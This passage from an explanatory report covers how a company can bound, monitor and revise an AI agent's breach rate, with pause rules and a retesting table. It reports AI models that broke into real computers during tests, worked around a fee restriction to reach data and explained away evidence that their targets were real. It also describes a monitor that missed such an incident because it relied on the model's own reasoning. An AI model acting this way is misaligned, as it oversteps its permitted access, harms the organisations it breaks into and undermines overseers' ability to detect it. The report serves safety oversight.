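The bound of one in 18,000 therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. It may be much too high, because ordinary users don't tell the model to attack a computer and the tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, which is why Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it could also be too low, because many ordinary agents have internet access by design, and a customer may be using a model with a higher breach rate than the mix of models in the review.

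The bound also covers only one kind of breach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Counting those cases as breaches would give a higher rate for the same models.

Detection is uncertain too. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the target as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given that reasoning and about 50% without it.

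### When to revise or withdraw an estimate

Kalra and Paddock recommend regulation designed from the start to change, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that regulators adjust as they learn. A company can similarly write down, before release, which events will make it revise its loss estimate.

For example, after five clean stages the email company has a record of 96,000 tasks and an upper bound on the breach rate of one in 32,000. It decides to pause if it sees two breaches in the next 96,000 tasks. It has an 80% chance of pausing if the true rate is at the bound, and about a 4% chance of pausing needlessly if the true rate is ten times lower. If a change in the agent raises the rate to one in 10,000, the pause will come after about 20,000 tasks on average.

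Some events warrant a pause before anyone knows how many incidents occurred. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found signs of internet access, and identified the three incidents the next day.

A new explanation of the incidents can also change an estimate. In July Anthropic described them as more an operational failure than a model failure, which implied that closing the connection would fix most of the problem. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The models then needed retesting, and Anthropic expanded its pre-release tests to include exercises with no permitted solution.

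| Event | What to do with the estimate | What to retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A breach of a kind that the test covered | Recalculate it, and pause if the count reaches the agreed limit | The repaired agent, on new trials |
| A breach by a route that the test did not cover | Withdraw it for that kind of harm | The agent, in new scenarios that include the route |
| A new model, tool, permission or safeguard | Use the old record only as a partial prior | The whole agent, in its new configuration |
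| A breach that the monitor missed | Search the old logs again and lower the monitor's assumed sensitivity | The monitor, with planted breaches |
| More attacks, or a larger prize for attackers | Recalculate exposures and severity | The agent, against skilled attackers |
| No event for an agreed period, such as 90 days | Let it expire | The agent, on a fresh sample of tasks and attacks |

A company that withdraws an estimate can return to a deployment stage that the remaining evidence supports, instead of switching the agent off. For example, if it replaces the model and runs 1,000 clean trials on ordinary tasks, then under the doubling rule the new agent can do 1,000 real tasks, even if the old one was doing 2 million a year.
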